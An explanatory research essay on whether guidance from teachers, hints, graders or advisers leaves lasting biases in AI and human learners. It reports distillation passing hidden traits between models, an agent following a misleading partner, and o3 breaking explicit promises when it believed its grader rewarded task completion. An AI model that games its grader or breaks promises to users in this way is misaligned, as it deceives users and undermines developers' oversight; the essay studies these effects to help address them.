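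Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found stronger transfer between two much larger models from different companies. They instructed a Qwen model to love a certain animal, had it answer chat questions and mathematics problems, and trained a Llama model on the answers. They first removed any answer that mentioned the animal or related words, and had another model look for subtler references. The student still named the teacher's favourite 34% of the time, on average across three animals. They caution that the training may partly have made the word more likely to come up, without creating a real preference. More complex traits passed much less readily to a student with a different base model.

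Both papers measure the trait at the end of distillation. They show that it persists without the teacher, but not that it would persist after further training on an unrelated task, so they don't establish a lasting bias in the strict sense.

Some changes to the training data removed most of the trait but preserved the skill. Prasanna and colleagues trained one student on 16,000 different examples and another on 1,000 examples repeated 16 times. Repetition cut the animal preference from 34% to 2% without reducing the gain in mathematics. They suggest that the student memorised particular wordings instead of learning a faint pattern spread across many examples, but they haven't established the cause.

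Having the student model rephrase each of the teacher's answers in one go also weakened the trait, reducing the preference to 5%, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 77% to 53%. Rephrasing only the questions did not reduce accuracy, but it left the preference at 22%. Inoculation prompting, in which the student trains with an instruction to show the unwanted trait, also preserved accuracy. But it worked well only when the instruction identified the animal, so a developer would need to know what the teacher might pass on.

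## Can a learner come to value following the guide?

A learner could come to value following the guide, beyond just copying a teacher's habits, and so follow even when that means failing at the task. A good guide makes this hard to detect. If the guide is always right during training, an agent that follows the guide earns exactly the same reward as one that pursues the task.

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Each parcel has a room number on its label, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching that room and 0 for any other. During training, a person walks ahead of it to the right room.

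| Label | The guide walks to | Reward for following the guide | Reward for obeying the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 3 | Room 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 7 | Room 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Room 3 | No guide | Depends on what the robot does alone | 1 |
| Room 3 | Room 7 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last case is sure to separate the two rules. Withdrawing the guide might not, because the robot could follow the guide when there is one and read the label when there isn't. This mixed rule earns full reward with or without a guide, so even a million solo deliveries would not rule it out. The bias would appear when someone walked ahead of the robot to the wrong room.

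A guide who rarely makes mistakes is only slightly more revealing than one who never does. If the guide goes to the wrong room 1% of the time, following loses 0.01 per delivery on average. The plain softmax learner then recovers a hundred times more slowly than it would if following lost 1 per delivery. A learner that starts with a logit gap of 5 in favour of following needs about 7,900 units of time to return to even odds at the 0.01 loss.

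### An agent that follows its partner into penalties

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that met the equivalent of the last case and followed the guide. They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent is capable of the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour there fits some other goal. They provisionally call an agent capable of a task if a little tuning would be enough to make it do the task well, and they attribute a goal to an agent whenever its behaviour amounts to doing some task well.

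An agent can also fail in a new situation because it is no longer competent there. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that improving an agent's model of how the world works should reduce incompetence, but if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, it also makes the agent better at reaching that goal.

The agent comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022). It moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and at least four coloured spheres, which it must visit in a cyclic order. The order is chosen at random for each episode and hidden from the agent. The agent gets 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct one after that, loses 1 for a wrong sphere, and gets 0 for re-entering the sphere it has just left. Either direction around the cycle counts as correct.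 A random guess at the order has a 1 in 3 chance of being right with four spheres, 1 in 12 with five and 1 in 60 with six, so an agent without a guide is likely to lose points while finding the order.

During training, an expert bot that knew the order was often present. The agent earned no reward for following the bot, but the team also trained the agent's network to predict where the bot was. This directed the agent's attention to the bot and gave it some help in learning to follow, beyond the task's reward. The agent did learn to follow. Each task had two equally good directions, and the bot showed only one. The agent consistently went the bot's way, which showed that it was using the bot's information.

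For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy. If every sphere after the first is wrong, ten visits earn 1 − 9 = −8, whereas an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with 0 or 1. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had enough information to stop following and explore. It still navigated obstacles competently, whereas it got stuck when the researchers instead turned its view upside down.

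This is good evidence that guidance can change what an agent pursues in new situations, but not that the change lasts, because the network's weights stayed fixed during the test. Some training alongside anti-experts might have removed the behaviour quickly.

Worked examples can have a similar effect on a language model, without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher first asked "What's 6?" The prompt also told it to give the value once it knew all the variables, but always asking a question before answering fitted the ten dialogues as well as the intended rule did.

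### Removing the guide and varying the guide

The Cultural General Intelligence Team sometimes removed the expert partway through a training episode, so the agent had to carry on alone. The team lists these removals among the ingredients the agent needed. The agent learned from them to remember the expert's route, and could repeat it long after the expert had left.

But the agent was still repeating the expert's route, and in the next episode, which had a new order, it went back to following the expert. Removing the expert taught the agent to manage alone but gave it no practice in doubting what the expert showed. In the parcel example, this is like adding deliveries without a guide but none with a mistaken guide.

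Varying the guide should work better. Shah and colleagues report that the team suggested training the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns which ones to follow. When Shah and colleagues tested more varied training on the game in which agents run past the coin, it prevented the failure.

They found the same in a grid game where an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone, and so ate fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200 steps. The first agent had never received a reward for a shield, so its training did contain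 evidence about what mattered, but it didn't contain enough situations in which collecting shields was a mistake.

The Cultural General Intelligence Team argues that an agent cannot learn from reward to follow an expert if it keeps its estimates in a table, sees everything relevant, and earns rewards that don't depend on the expert. Each state already contains all the information that determines the reward, so the expert's behaviour adds nothing. A parcel robot of this kind would learn each combination of label and guide separately, so it would have no learned preference for the combination it had never seen. A neural network extends some rule to that combination, but the reward did not determine which one.

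### Following can win even when it costs reward

The agents above rarely or never saw the guide fail, but Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) let it fail often in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They used GRPO to train a small language model on four-option arithmetic questions, with a hint in each prompt such as "Another person suggested D." Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they agreed with the hint. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Each run used 1,600 questions, and they ran every condition with three seeds.

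They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and changed which wrong answer the hint suggested. When the training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, changing the hint made almost no difference to the model's answers. When they had been right half the time, one run in three followed almost every wrong hint. At 75% and at 90%, two runs in three did.

Following was not the best policy in any of these runs. A model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so a model that followed hints that were right half the time gave up nearly half the available reward. A plausible explanation is that following earned more reward early in training, when the model could not yet do the arithmetic and a hint was right half the time but a guess only a quarter of the time. Once the model follows every hint, all eight of its answers to a question agree and earn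 the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from.

So an unintended rule can survive even when the reward distinguishes it from the intended one. The rule the agent ended up with also depended on the seed, which we would not expect if the reward alone determined the outcome.

Soubki and colleagues track such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Give every answer a score *s* for the trait, say 1 if it follows the hint and 0 if not, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average score before the step is E[s] and the average after it is E[ωs], where both averages use the old probabilities. Since the new probabilities must add up to 1, E[ω] = 1, and the change in the trait is

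ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose 20% of answers follow the hint, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance between following the hint and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises to 24%. The share rises whenever these answers gain probability, whatever the reason, even if the reward has no term for hints.

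Soubki and colleagues kept the hints in their test prompts, so they measured the influence of a guide that was still present. The equation also applies after the guide is gone. If prompts contain no hints, no answer can follow one, so every score is 0, the covariance is 0, and training on those prompts applies no selection to the trait as measured on them. This training might still have a side effect, perhaps a weak one, on how the model responds to prompts with hints, because the same weights handle both kinds of prompt and better arithmetic could carry over.

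### Does reward build goals or select policies?

Researchers disagree about how reward gives an agent its goals, and the two main views have different implications for early guidance.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In a policy gradient method, the reward only scales an update to the network, making what the network has just done more or less likely to happen again. The network need never represent the reward or aim at it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner strongly disagrees with those who expect training to produce agents like this.

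Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example of a computational pattern in which an agent grabs any trash it detects near the centre of its view. Rewarding the agent for tidying gives this pattern more influence. If a guide always pointed at the trash, the reward could just as well strengthen a pattern of going where the guide points.

The best argument for this view is that training can only reinforce what an agent does. An early habit affects what the agent does next, and therefore what reward can strengthen later. If this is right, the effects of guidance can easily persist after the guide is gone. The habit of following stays in the network until something weakens it, and the agent's other habits may keep the agent out of situations that would weaken it.

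On the opposing view, training is a search for policies that score well. A habit that lowers reward is at a disadvantage whenever the agent also samples something better, however the agent acquired the habit. With enough exploration, learners with different histories should therefore end up with similar policies, and early guidance should matter only if it leaves the agent with a policy that scores as well as any other. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that the character a language model acquired in earlier training can drift substantially during reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning achieves the rewarded outcome.

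Turner's essay drew much criticism on forums. The thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another objection was that people, and any agent that plans ahead with a model of the world, can work out what will bring reward and pursue it. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods without such a model. One commenter thought the mistake Turner was correcting was less common than Turner supposed. Another complained that "the agent's target" can mean either what the training algorithm maximises or what the trained policy aims at. This seems to me the most useful criticism, because an algorithm that maximises reward can still produce a policy that follows a guide.

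The two views also partly agree about what happens after guidance is withdrawn. If following never reduces reward once the guide leaves, as in the robot's solo deliveries, selection has nothing to act on, and both views allow the bias to last. They disagree when following reduces reward in cases the agent rarely meets. The results for simple learners support each view under different conditions. A plain softmax learner in a single-state task keeps trying every action and eventually recovers, while natural policy gradient with sampled rewards can commit permanently to a poor option.

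Toy models of language model training give similarly mixed results. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, emphasises "rich-get-richer" dynamics, which make the model's starting point important. *Physics of RL* finds that reasoning aimed at reward itself can become dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start, if the training is diverse enough.

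A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a specialised habit works in only one environment and has a 20% starting probability there, while a general strategy works in every environment and starts at 1%. Suppose also that each environment strengthens a strategy in proportion to its probability. With 10 environments, the general strategy gets a total push of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, half the 0.2 that each specialised habit gets, so the habits grow faster. With 100 environments, it gets 1, five times as much as any habit. The general strategy gets the larger push only when there are more than 20 environments, because that is enough diversity to outweigh its lower starting probability.

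Following a guide is also a general strategy, because it works wherever the guide is reliable. So adding more tasks with the same trustworthy guide should favour following the guide over learning the tasks, while adding guides who are sometimes wrong should favour learning the tasks. "More diverse training" is therefore poor advice unless it specifies whether to vary the tasks or the guides.

### Models that side with their grader

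A grader, the automated process that scores a language model's answers, creates the same problem as a reliable guide. A model that pursues high scores from the grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition is narrower in one respect than Turner's "reward optimizer", which need not represent reward at all.

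The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

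They applied this to different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. At a late stage, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% if they described one that rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also generally became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, though not equally in every test. Their preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other.

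The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Since o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently, this doesn't refute the original result, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model seek reward.

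The o3 experiment is better evidence about what these models learned than about how they learned it. Training seems to have made the grader's approval a target, but this could also happen on Turner's account. If reasoning about the grader often came before a reward, we would expect the reward to strengthen that reasoning.

It is also only indirect evidence about what happens after the guide is gone. Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, nothing keeps a reward-seeking model doing what its developers intend, because the approval it pursued no longer exists. A model that pleases graders only as a means to something else would have no reason to continue. These are arguments about what might happen. The promise-breaking rates show how strongly the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about the grader at two points in training, but they don't show how long that dependence would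 last if training continued without a grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that spread a trait. It aims to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause. The framework describes pressures acting while a model trains, and a guide who has left exerts none. The guide's influence therefore depends on the traits the model already has and whether those traits still correlate with reward.

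### Telling a habit, a belief and a goal apart

A learner may keep following a guide for different reasons. It may follow out of habit, with the sight of the guide triggering the behavior whatever the result. It may follow because it believes the guide reliably leads to a reward. Or following may be its goal, so that it finds new ways to follow even when it predicts that doing so will reduce its reward.

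Researchers could test the parcel robot for this. They would first train it until it correctly predicts that following the guide will earn nothing. They would then give it a parcel with a readable label, once with the guide in plain view and once with the guide behind a closed door, in a building where it has never had to open a door to find anyone.

| Why the robot followed | Guide in plain view | Guide behind a closed door |
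|---|---|---|
| Habit | Follows the guide | Obeys the label |
| Belief that the guide is reliable | Obeys the label | Obeys the label |
| Goal of following | Follows the guide | Opens the door and follows |

The door has to be new to the robot, since otherwise opening it could also be a habit. It is just as important to check the robot's predictions, which the sphere experiment did not do. The agent in that experiment kept following its partner while it lost points. This looks like a habit or a goal, but the agent may have kept predicting that the next sphere would be the right one. No partner had ever misled it in training, so it may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence against its partner.

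With a language model, invented documents could replace the closed door. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so a fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain the result. The next step would be to teach one copy of the model that a grader used to reward finishing the task, teach another that the grader used to reward honesty, and teach both that no grader will ever see this piece of work. If the first copy still broke its promise more often than the second, the grader's old preference would still be affecting a model that believed no one was grading.

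## Do people keep favouring what they were advised to choose?

People often keep favouring what they were advised to choose, at least over the few hundred choices of a typical experiment. Psychologists have tested this by giving people advice once and then letting them learn by trial and error. The adviser is gone and the rewards include no bonus for following the advice, so if it still affects choices at the end, it must have changed something in the person. Researchers can't easily tell what changed, because they can't read a person's value estimates directly, as an engineer can read a program's.

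### One recommendation and 168 choices

In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) asked 21 people to choose 168 times among four decks of cards that produced gains and losses. Beforehand, each person received a form on which someone who had already done the task had marked one deck. Participants knew that the adviser's pay depended partly on how much the participants won, so they had reason to trust the advice but couldn't be sure of it.

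Two of the four decks were good and had identical payoffs, and the other two were bad and also had identical payoffs. Whichever deck the adviser recommended, there was another exactly as good. Choices of that matching deck serve as the comparison in place of an unguided learner, because the same person can't learn the task both with and without advice. Participants chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and the matching deck 21.5%, and the preference lasted throughout the task.

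This preference did no harm to the 16 of the 21 who received good advice, because no other deck paid better than the one they favoured. Only five received bad advice, so the study is weak evidence that people persist in a mistake. These five chose the good decks significantly less often than the others did in the first half of the task, but in the second half the difference was smaller and no longer significant. Biele and colleagues conclude that the five had largely caught up through their own experience. That is plausible, but with such a small group a real difference could easily go undetected.

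A preference between equal options can also last without any special effect of advice. *The road not taken* (2026) describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people started with a false impression that one of two identical options was better. When both options gave a reward 75% of the time, people tended to settle on one early and kept the false impression to the end. When both gave a reward only 25% of the time, people sampled the two more evenly and corrected the impression. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) found that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their own choice, even when nobody has advised them. Advice might therefore matter mainly because it determines which option a person tries first.

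Biele and colleagues partly ruled this out. In all their models, people try the recommended deck first, and in one of them advice has no other effect. The data supported their best model over that one by a factor of about 40. But in the simpler model people learn equally from good and bad surprises, so it leaves out the tendency that Palminteri and colleagues found.

### Four ways advice could persist

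Let q be a person's estimate of an option's value, r the option's latest outcome and α the learning rate. After each choice, an ordinary learner updates q to q + α(r − q), and tends to pick the option with the highest q. Researchers have proposed four ways advice could change this process.

If advice starts the advised option with a higher expected value (q) but leaves the updates unchanged, the advantage decays like any other mistaken starting estimate. At a learning rate of 0.2, an initial advantage of 0.5 falls to 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05, after ten choices of that option.

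**An outcome bonus.** The person values every outcome of the advised option at a constant amount *b* above what it is worth:

q ← q + α(r + b − q)

If *b* is 0.5, the advantage starts at zero and grows to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.45, after ten choices. It stays close to 0.5 as long as the person keeps adding the bonus. The bonus also makes the person treat a loss smaller than *b* as a gain.

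**Distorted learning.** The person learns faster from outcomes that agree with the advice and more slowly from outcomes that contradict it. Suppose a symbol pays 1 on 30% of choices and 0 on the rest, and the usual learning rate is 0.1. If advice doubles the rate for rewards and halves it for failures, the average estimate stops moving when

0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.7 × 0.05 × q,

which gives a q of about 0.63. If advice triples one rate and cuts the other to a third, the estimate settles at about 0.79, so the symbol looks better than one that really pays 70% of the time. More practice doesn't help, because the person misjudges each new outcome in the same way.

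With a **choice bias**, the person learns accurate estimates but adds a constant ρ to the advised option's estimate when choosing, so they may choose it even after learning that it is worse.

A higher initial expectation alone can't explain a preference that lasts for 168 choices, unless the expectation is very high or the person learns very slowly. Biele and colleagues found that models with an outcome bonus fitted best, whether or not they also included a higher initial expectation. This agreed with two earlier experiments by Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning* (2009).

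Brain scans gave some support to the idea that following advice adds a constant bonus to the outcome. In the septal area and the left caudate, two regions that respond to reward, gains produced a larger signal after people had followed the advice, and losses produced a smaller drop. The signal in the septal area did not change detectably between the first and second half of the task, as expected if the bonus is constant. However, participants chose when to follow the advice, so something else about those trials could have caused the difference.

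### False advice about one symbol

In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) falsely told participants that a particular symbol was the most likely, or the least likely, to be correct. The instruction influenced their choices despite feedback to the contrary. Doll and colleagues simulated two brain circuits that could produce this. In one, the instruction distorts what the brain's reward system learns. In the other, the reward system learns the true odds, but the instruction overrides it at the moment of choice. Both simulations reproduced the main behaviour, and the model that best fitted people's choices was one in which the instruction distorts learning.

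Doll, Hutchison and Frank reached the same conclusion in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias* (2011). According to a Brown University news release (2011), the people who held on to wrong advice longest were more likely, in a later test, to choose symbols they had been told were correct over symbols that were better.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of experiment and came to a different conclusion. They analysed 103 people, after excluding 23 who had missed too many trials or had not learned the symbols that came without advice. Participants saw three fixed pairs of symbols and learned from feedback which symbol in each pair was correct more often. Before starting, participants read on screen that one symbol, D, had "the best chance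 of being correct". This was false, because the other symbol in its pair, C, was correct more often. A third pair, E and F, had the same odds as C and D but came with no advice.

Participants chose between C and D 80 times with feedback. The coefficients that Tardiff and colleagues report imply that a typical participant picked the better symbol about 43% of the time, compared with about 66% when choosing between E and F. Participants moved away from the advice during training, but not far enough. In a final test without feedback, they chose between all possible pairs. D and F had paid off equally often, yet the odds that a participant preferred D to F were almost five to one.

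Individual results varied widely around the average. Seven participants shared a combination of two gene variants that affect dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. As a group, they showed no sign of learning to go against the advice, and when tested, all seven chose D over F every time. Seven people are too few to establish a genetic cause, but their results show how completely advice can override feedback in some people.

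Tardiff and colleagues then compared four models, using a score called AIC that rewards a close fit and penalises adjustable parameters. Lower is better.

| Model | AIC, training | AIC, test |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of advice | 27,706 | 10,129 |
| Distorted learning | 27,626 | 9,756 |
| Choice bias that shrinks with certainty | 27,630 | 10,321 |
| Constant choice bias | 27,392 | 9,433 |

The constant choice bias model had the best score in both phases, but much of its lead over the distorted-learning model comes from the penalty for extra parameters. The distorted-learning model has one more parameter per person, which adds 206 points to its penalty across 103 people. That accounts for most of the 234-point gap in training and nearly two thirds of the 322-point gap at test. A simpler distorted-learning model, with a single parameter for both gains and losses, might have scored nearly as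 well.

### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement with Biele and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because neither study compared its winning model with the other's. Tardiff and colleagues did not fit a model with a constant outcome bonus. In all the alternatives that Biele and colleagues describe, advice changes people's expectations or their response to outcomes, not the choice itself. The two winning models are also hard to tell apart once a person has had some practice. A learner whose estimate has come to include a bonus of 0.5 chooses almost exactly like one with an accurate estimate and a choice bias of 0.5.

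The two differ most at the start, because an outcome bonus takes several choices to build up, whereas a choice bias has its full effect immediately. Tardiff and colleagues' participants did worst on C and D early on and then improved, which fits a choice bias combined with accurate learning. A large initial expectation would produce the same early pattern, but it should have faded further by the final test.

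The situations also differed. Biele and colleagues' participants got usually good advice from an experienced person with a stake in their success, so rating the outcomes of following it more highly would have done them little harm. Tardiff and colleagues' participants saw a false statement on a screen and then got feedback that kept contradicting it.

A test without feedback shows that the preference survives when no new outcomes support it, but it cannot settle the question because participants still remember the instruction and can act on it. Researchers used to treat such tests as a fairly pure measure of what people had learned about each symbol. Tardiff and colleagues cite later work that casts doubt on that view, including a reanalysis that reinterpreted one apparent learning bias as a choice bias.

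A better experiment would cancel the advice just before the test, for example by telling participants that the adviser had picked a symbol at random. If they believed this, the four models would make different predictions.

| Effect of advice | With more practice | At test, once the person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Higher initial expectation | Fades | Only what had not yet faded |
| Outcome bonus | Builds up, then stays constant | Remains until new outcomes correct it |
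| Distorted learning | Settles at a wrong estimate | Remains until new outcomes correct it |
| Choice bias | Stays constant | Disappears at once |

Researchers who study imitation have a similar dispute. The review *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (2023) contrasts "decision biasing", in which other people's choices affect only what someone picks, with "value shaping", in which those choices change how much an option seems worth. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, found that value shaping explained their participants' choices better. The review calls for more evidence.

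Instructions don't always have a lasting effect. *The Curve of Learning With and Without Instructions* (2024) examined how quickly people responded to stimuli after repeated practice. Telling them the correct responses in advance made no difference to their final performance, though in one experiment it gave them a head start, as a higher initial expectation would. Old advice has little chance to override experience in such a task, because practice keeps confirming the right response. Feedback about cards and symbols, by contrast, is noisy, so people can blame a bad result on luck.

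### When the advice keeps coming

Outside the laboratory, people often hear from the same adviser many times, so they can learn how good the advice is. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes* (Pereg, Hertz and colleagues, 2024), 153 people chose between cards that paid $0 or $1. A computer generated a virtual teacher's pick on every trial but showed it on only 60% of them. Participants agreed with the teacher 66% of the time when they saw the pick and 48% when they did not.

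In the model that fitted best, the advised card's score is

ωQ(card) + (1 − ω)Q(following the teacher) + φ.

The first term is what the person has learned about the card, and the second is what they have learned about following this teacher. The last is a constant bias towards advice, whatever the teacher's record. Pereg and colleagues estimated ω at about 0.70 and φ at about 0.2. People therefore evaluate their advisers, but advice from someone with a poor record still gets a bonus equal to a fifth of the full reward.

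The constant bias seems to explain only part of why participants followed a new teacher's first advice, before they could have learned anything about that teacher. When Pereg and colleagues simulated learners with only this bias, the effect on those first trials was 0.20, compared with 0.64 in the real participants. People may trust a new teacher more at first than a constant bias can capture. The effect was smaller in a version with a lottery wheel instead of a teacher, so part of the bias appears to be social.

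These figures measure the effect of advice while a person can see it. To measure any lasting effect, researchers would need to check whether people prefer previously advised cards on the trials where the teacher gives no advice.

In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied information that people had many chances to disprove. They recruited 111 people for three tasks: feeling heat on the arm, watching videos of others in pain, and rotating objects mentally. Before each trial, participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed how intense earlier participants had found the same stimulus, but were in fact random. Participants rated what they expected, then what they experienced.

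High dots raised both ratings in all three tasks. The effect on experience shrank modestly over three days and up to 72 trials per task, but it was still substantial at the end. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain this with two mechanisms. In simplified form, the experience O is a mixture of the actual stimulus S and the expectation E:

O = (1 − ω)S + ωE

The person then moves their expectation towards that experience, E ← E + α(O − E), with a higher α when the surprise agrees with the dots.

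The mixing slows learning but can't stop it. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that each trial closes a fraction α(1 − ω) of the gap between expectation and stimulus. With α and ω both at 0.2, close to the weights they estimated, about 17% of the initial gap remains after ten trials, compared with 11% if experience were accurate.

Unequal learning rates can preserve the error indefinitely. Suppose the stimulus is equally often 40 or 60, and people learn at a rate of 0.3 from surprises that agree with the dots and 0.1 from surprises that contradict them. After high dots, the expectation E settles at 55, where 0.3 × (60 − E) = 0.1 × (E − 40). After low dots, it settles at 45. The dots carry no information about the stimulus, yet the gap of 10 in expectations never closes, and with ω at 0.2 it adds a gap of 2 to what people report feeling.

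Participants earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the results, partly because ratings also followed the real stimulus and changed with experience. A more important limit is that the dots appeared on every trial. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of misleading guidance can resist correction while the guidance continues, but not that it lasts after the guidance stops.

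### When a lasting bonus earns more

In simulations by Biele and colleagues, learners that permanently added a bonus to the value of the advised option usually earned more than learners that only started with a higher expectation of it. Both kinds of learner did 100-trial tasks with four options, which varied in difficulty and in the strength of the advice. The bonus usually helped more even when the advice was bad half the time. It did worse only when the task was hard and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option look better than a good one.

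The bonus helps because people choose noisily. Suppose a good deck is worth 1 and a bad one 0.6, and a person who knows this chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.5. The odds of choosing the good deck are then e^(0.4/0.5) to 1, so the person picks it 69% of the time. A bonus of 0.3 on the good deck raises this to 80%. Someone who always took the deck with the highest estimate would gain nothing from overrating the best one.

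If the adviser recommends the bad deck, the same bonus lowers the share of good choices to 55%. The person still prefers the good deck, because the bad deck scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the good deck scores 1. With a bonus of 0.5, the bad deck scores 1.1 and the person prefers it for as long as the bonus lasts.

In this example, a bonus of 0.3 loses slightly more from bad advice than it gains from good advice, so its advantage over an initial expectation when half the advice is bad must depend on how much harm the expectation does. Biele and colleagues explain that a learner with a wrong expectation avoids the better options until it has unlearned the advice. How long that takes depends on the size of the expectation, which they scaled by the number of trials. If the bad deck starts 10 points too high, a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 that values the good deck correctly must choose the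 bad one 15 times before the good one looks better, compared with twice if it starts 0.5 too high. The simulations are good evidence that a modest bonus can be useful, but the comparison would probably look different with a smaller initial expectation.

### How far the comparison with programs goes

A higher initial expectation behaves like potential-based shaping, which amounts to choosing the learner's starting estimates. It most closely resembles the version for actions, because the advice raises the estimate for one option and not the others. The outcome bonus is like a plain extra reward that the learner keeps giving itself. A designer can delete a bonus from a program's reward, but an adviser can't delete this one because the learner supplies it. A choice bias resembles the PIES method with an advice weight that never falls to zero.

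The correspondence is between equations, which may describe a person's choices well without describing what happens in the person's head. The card and symbol tasks are also much simpler than most tasks given to artificial agents. Each choice is rewarded immediately and doesn't affect which options come next, so these tasks can't show how advice about one step in a long sequence would persist.

People also know that they received advice, so if they find out that the adviser was guessing, they can reconsider every choice that depended on that advice. A simple value-learning program cannot do this because it stores only its estimates, not where they came from.

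## Does a language model trained with hints still perform without them?

In most published experiments, language models trained with hints do well without them, often better than models that never had hints. Developers usually worry that a model will fail once the hints are gone, whereas people in the advice experiments often held on to guidance for too long. The clearest failures come from showing the model the whole solution every time. Few researchers have checked whether hints also change how a model reasons.

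### Why a hard question may teach nothing

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward. On a mathematics question, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so this happens when the answers are all wrong or all right.

Let *p* be the model's chance of answering correctly and *G* the number of answers. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one right and one wrong answer, is

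1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers has only a 7.7% chance of being mixed, meaning that it contains both right and wrong answers. The model therefore learns nothing from the question about 92% of the time. A hint that raises the chance of success to 50% makes a mixed group 99.2% likely. Sampling 64 answers without a hint would also help, but it would produce a mixed group only 47% of the time and require eight times as many answers.

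*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits a solution into steps to explain why a model needs fewer attempts with a hint. If a solution has two steps and the model gets each right 1% of the time, it needs about 10,000 attempts to find the whole solution. If a hint supplies the first step, it needs about 100. But those successful answers give the model no direct practice at the first step, so it isn't obvious that training on them will help once the hint is gone.

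### What hints contain and how they end

Many hints are the opening part of a worked solution. *KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes earlier methods that always show a fixed share of the solution from those that adjust the share to the question's difficulty. Other hints state a general principle and are often written by a stronger model. The model being trained can also write its own hints. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it turns a reference solution into a hint and uses it only if all the answers in a first batch earned the same reward.

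A few selected principles can help a model more than a full set. When Yu and colleagues gave an untrained model every principle relevant to a question, about six on average, its accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 60.5% to 61.0%. With two or three selected principles, it rose to 63.9%.

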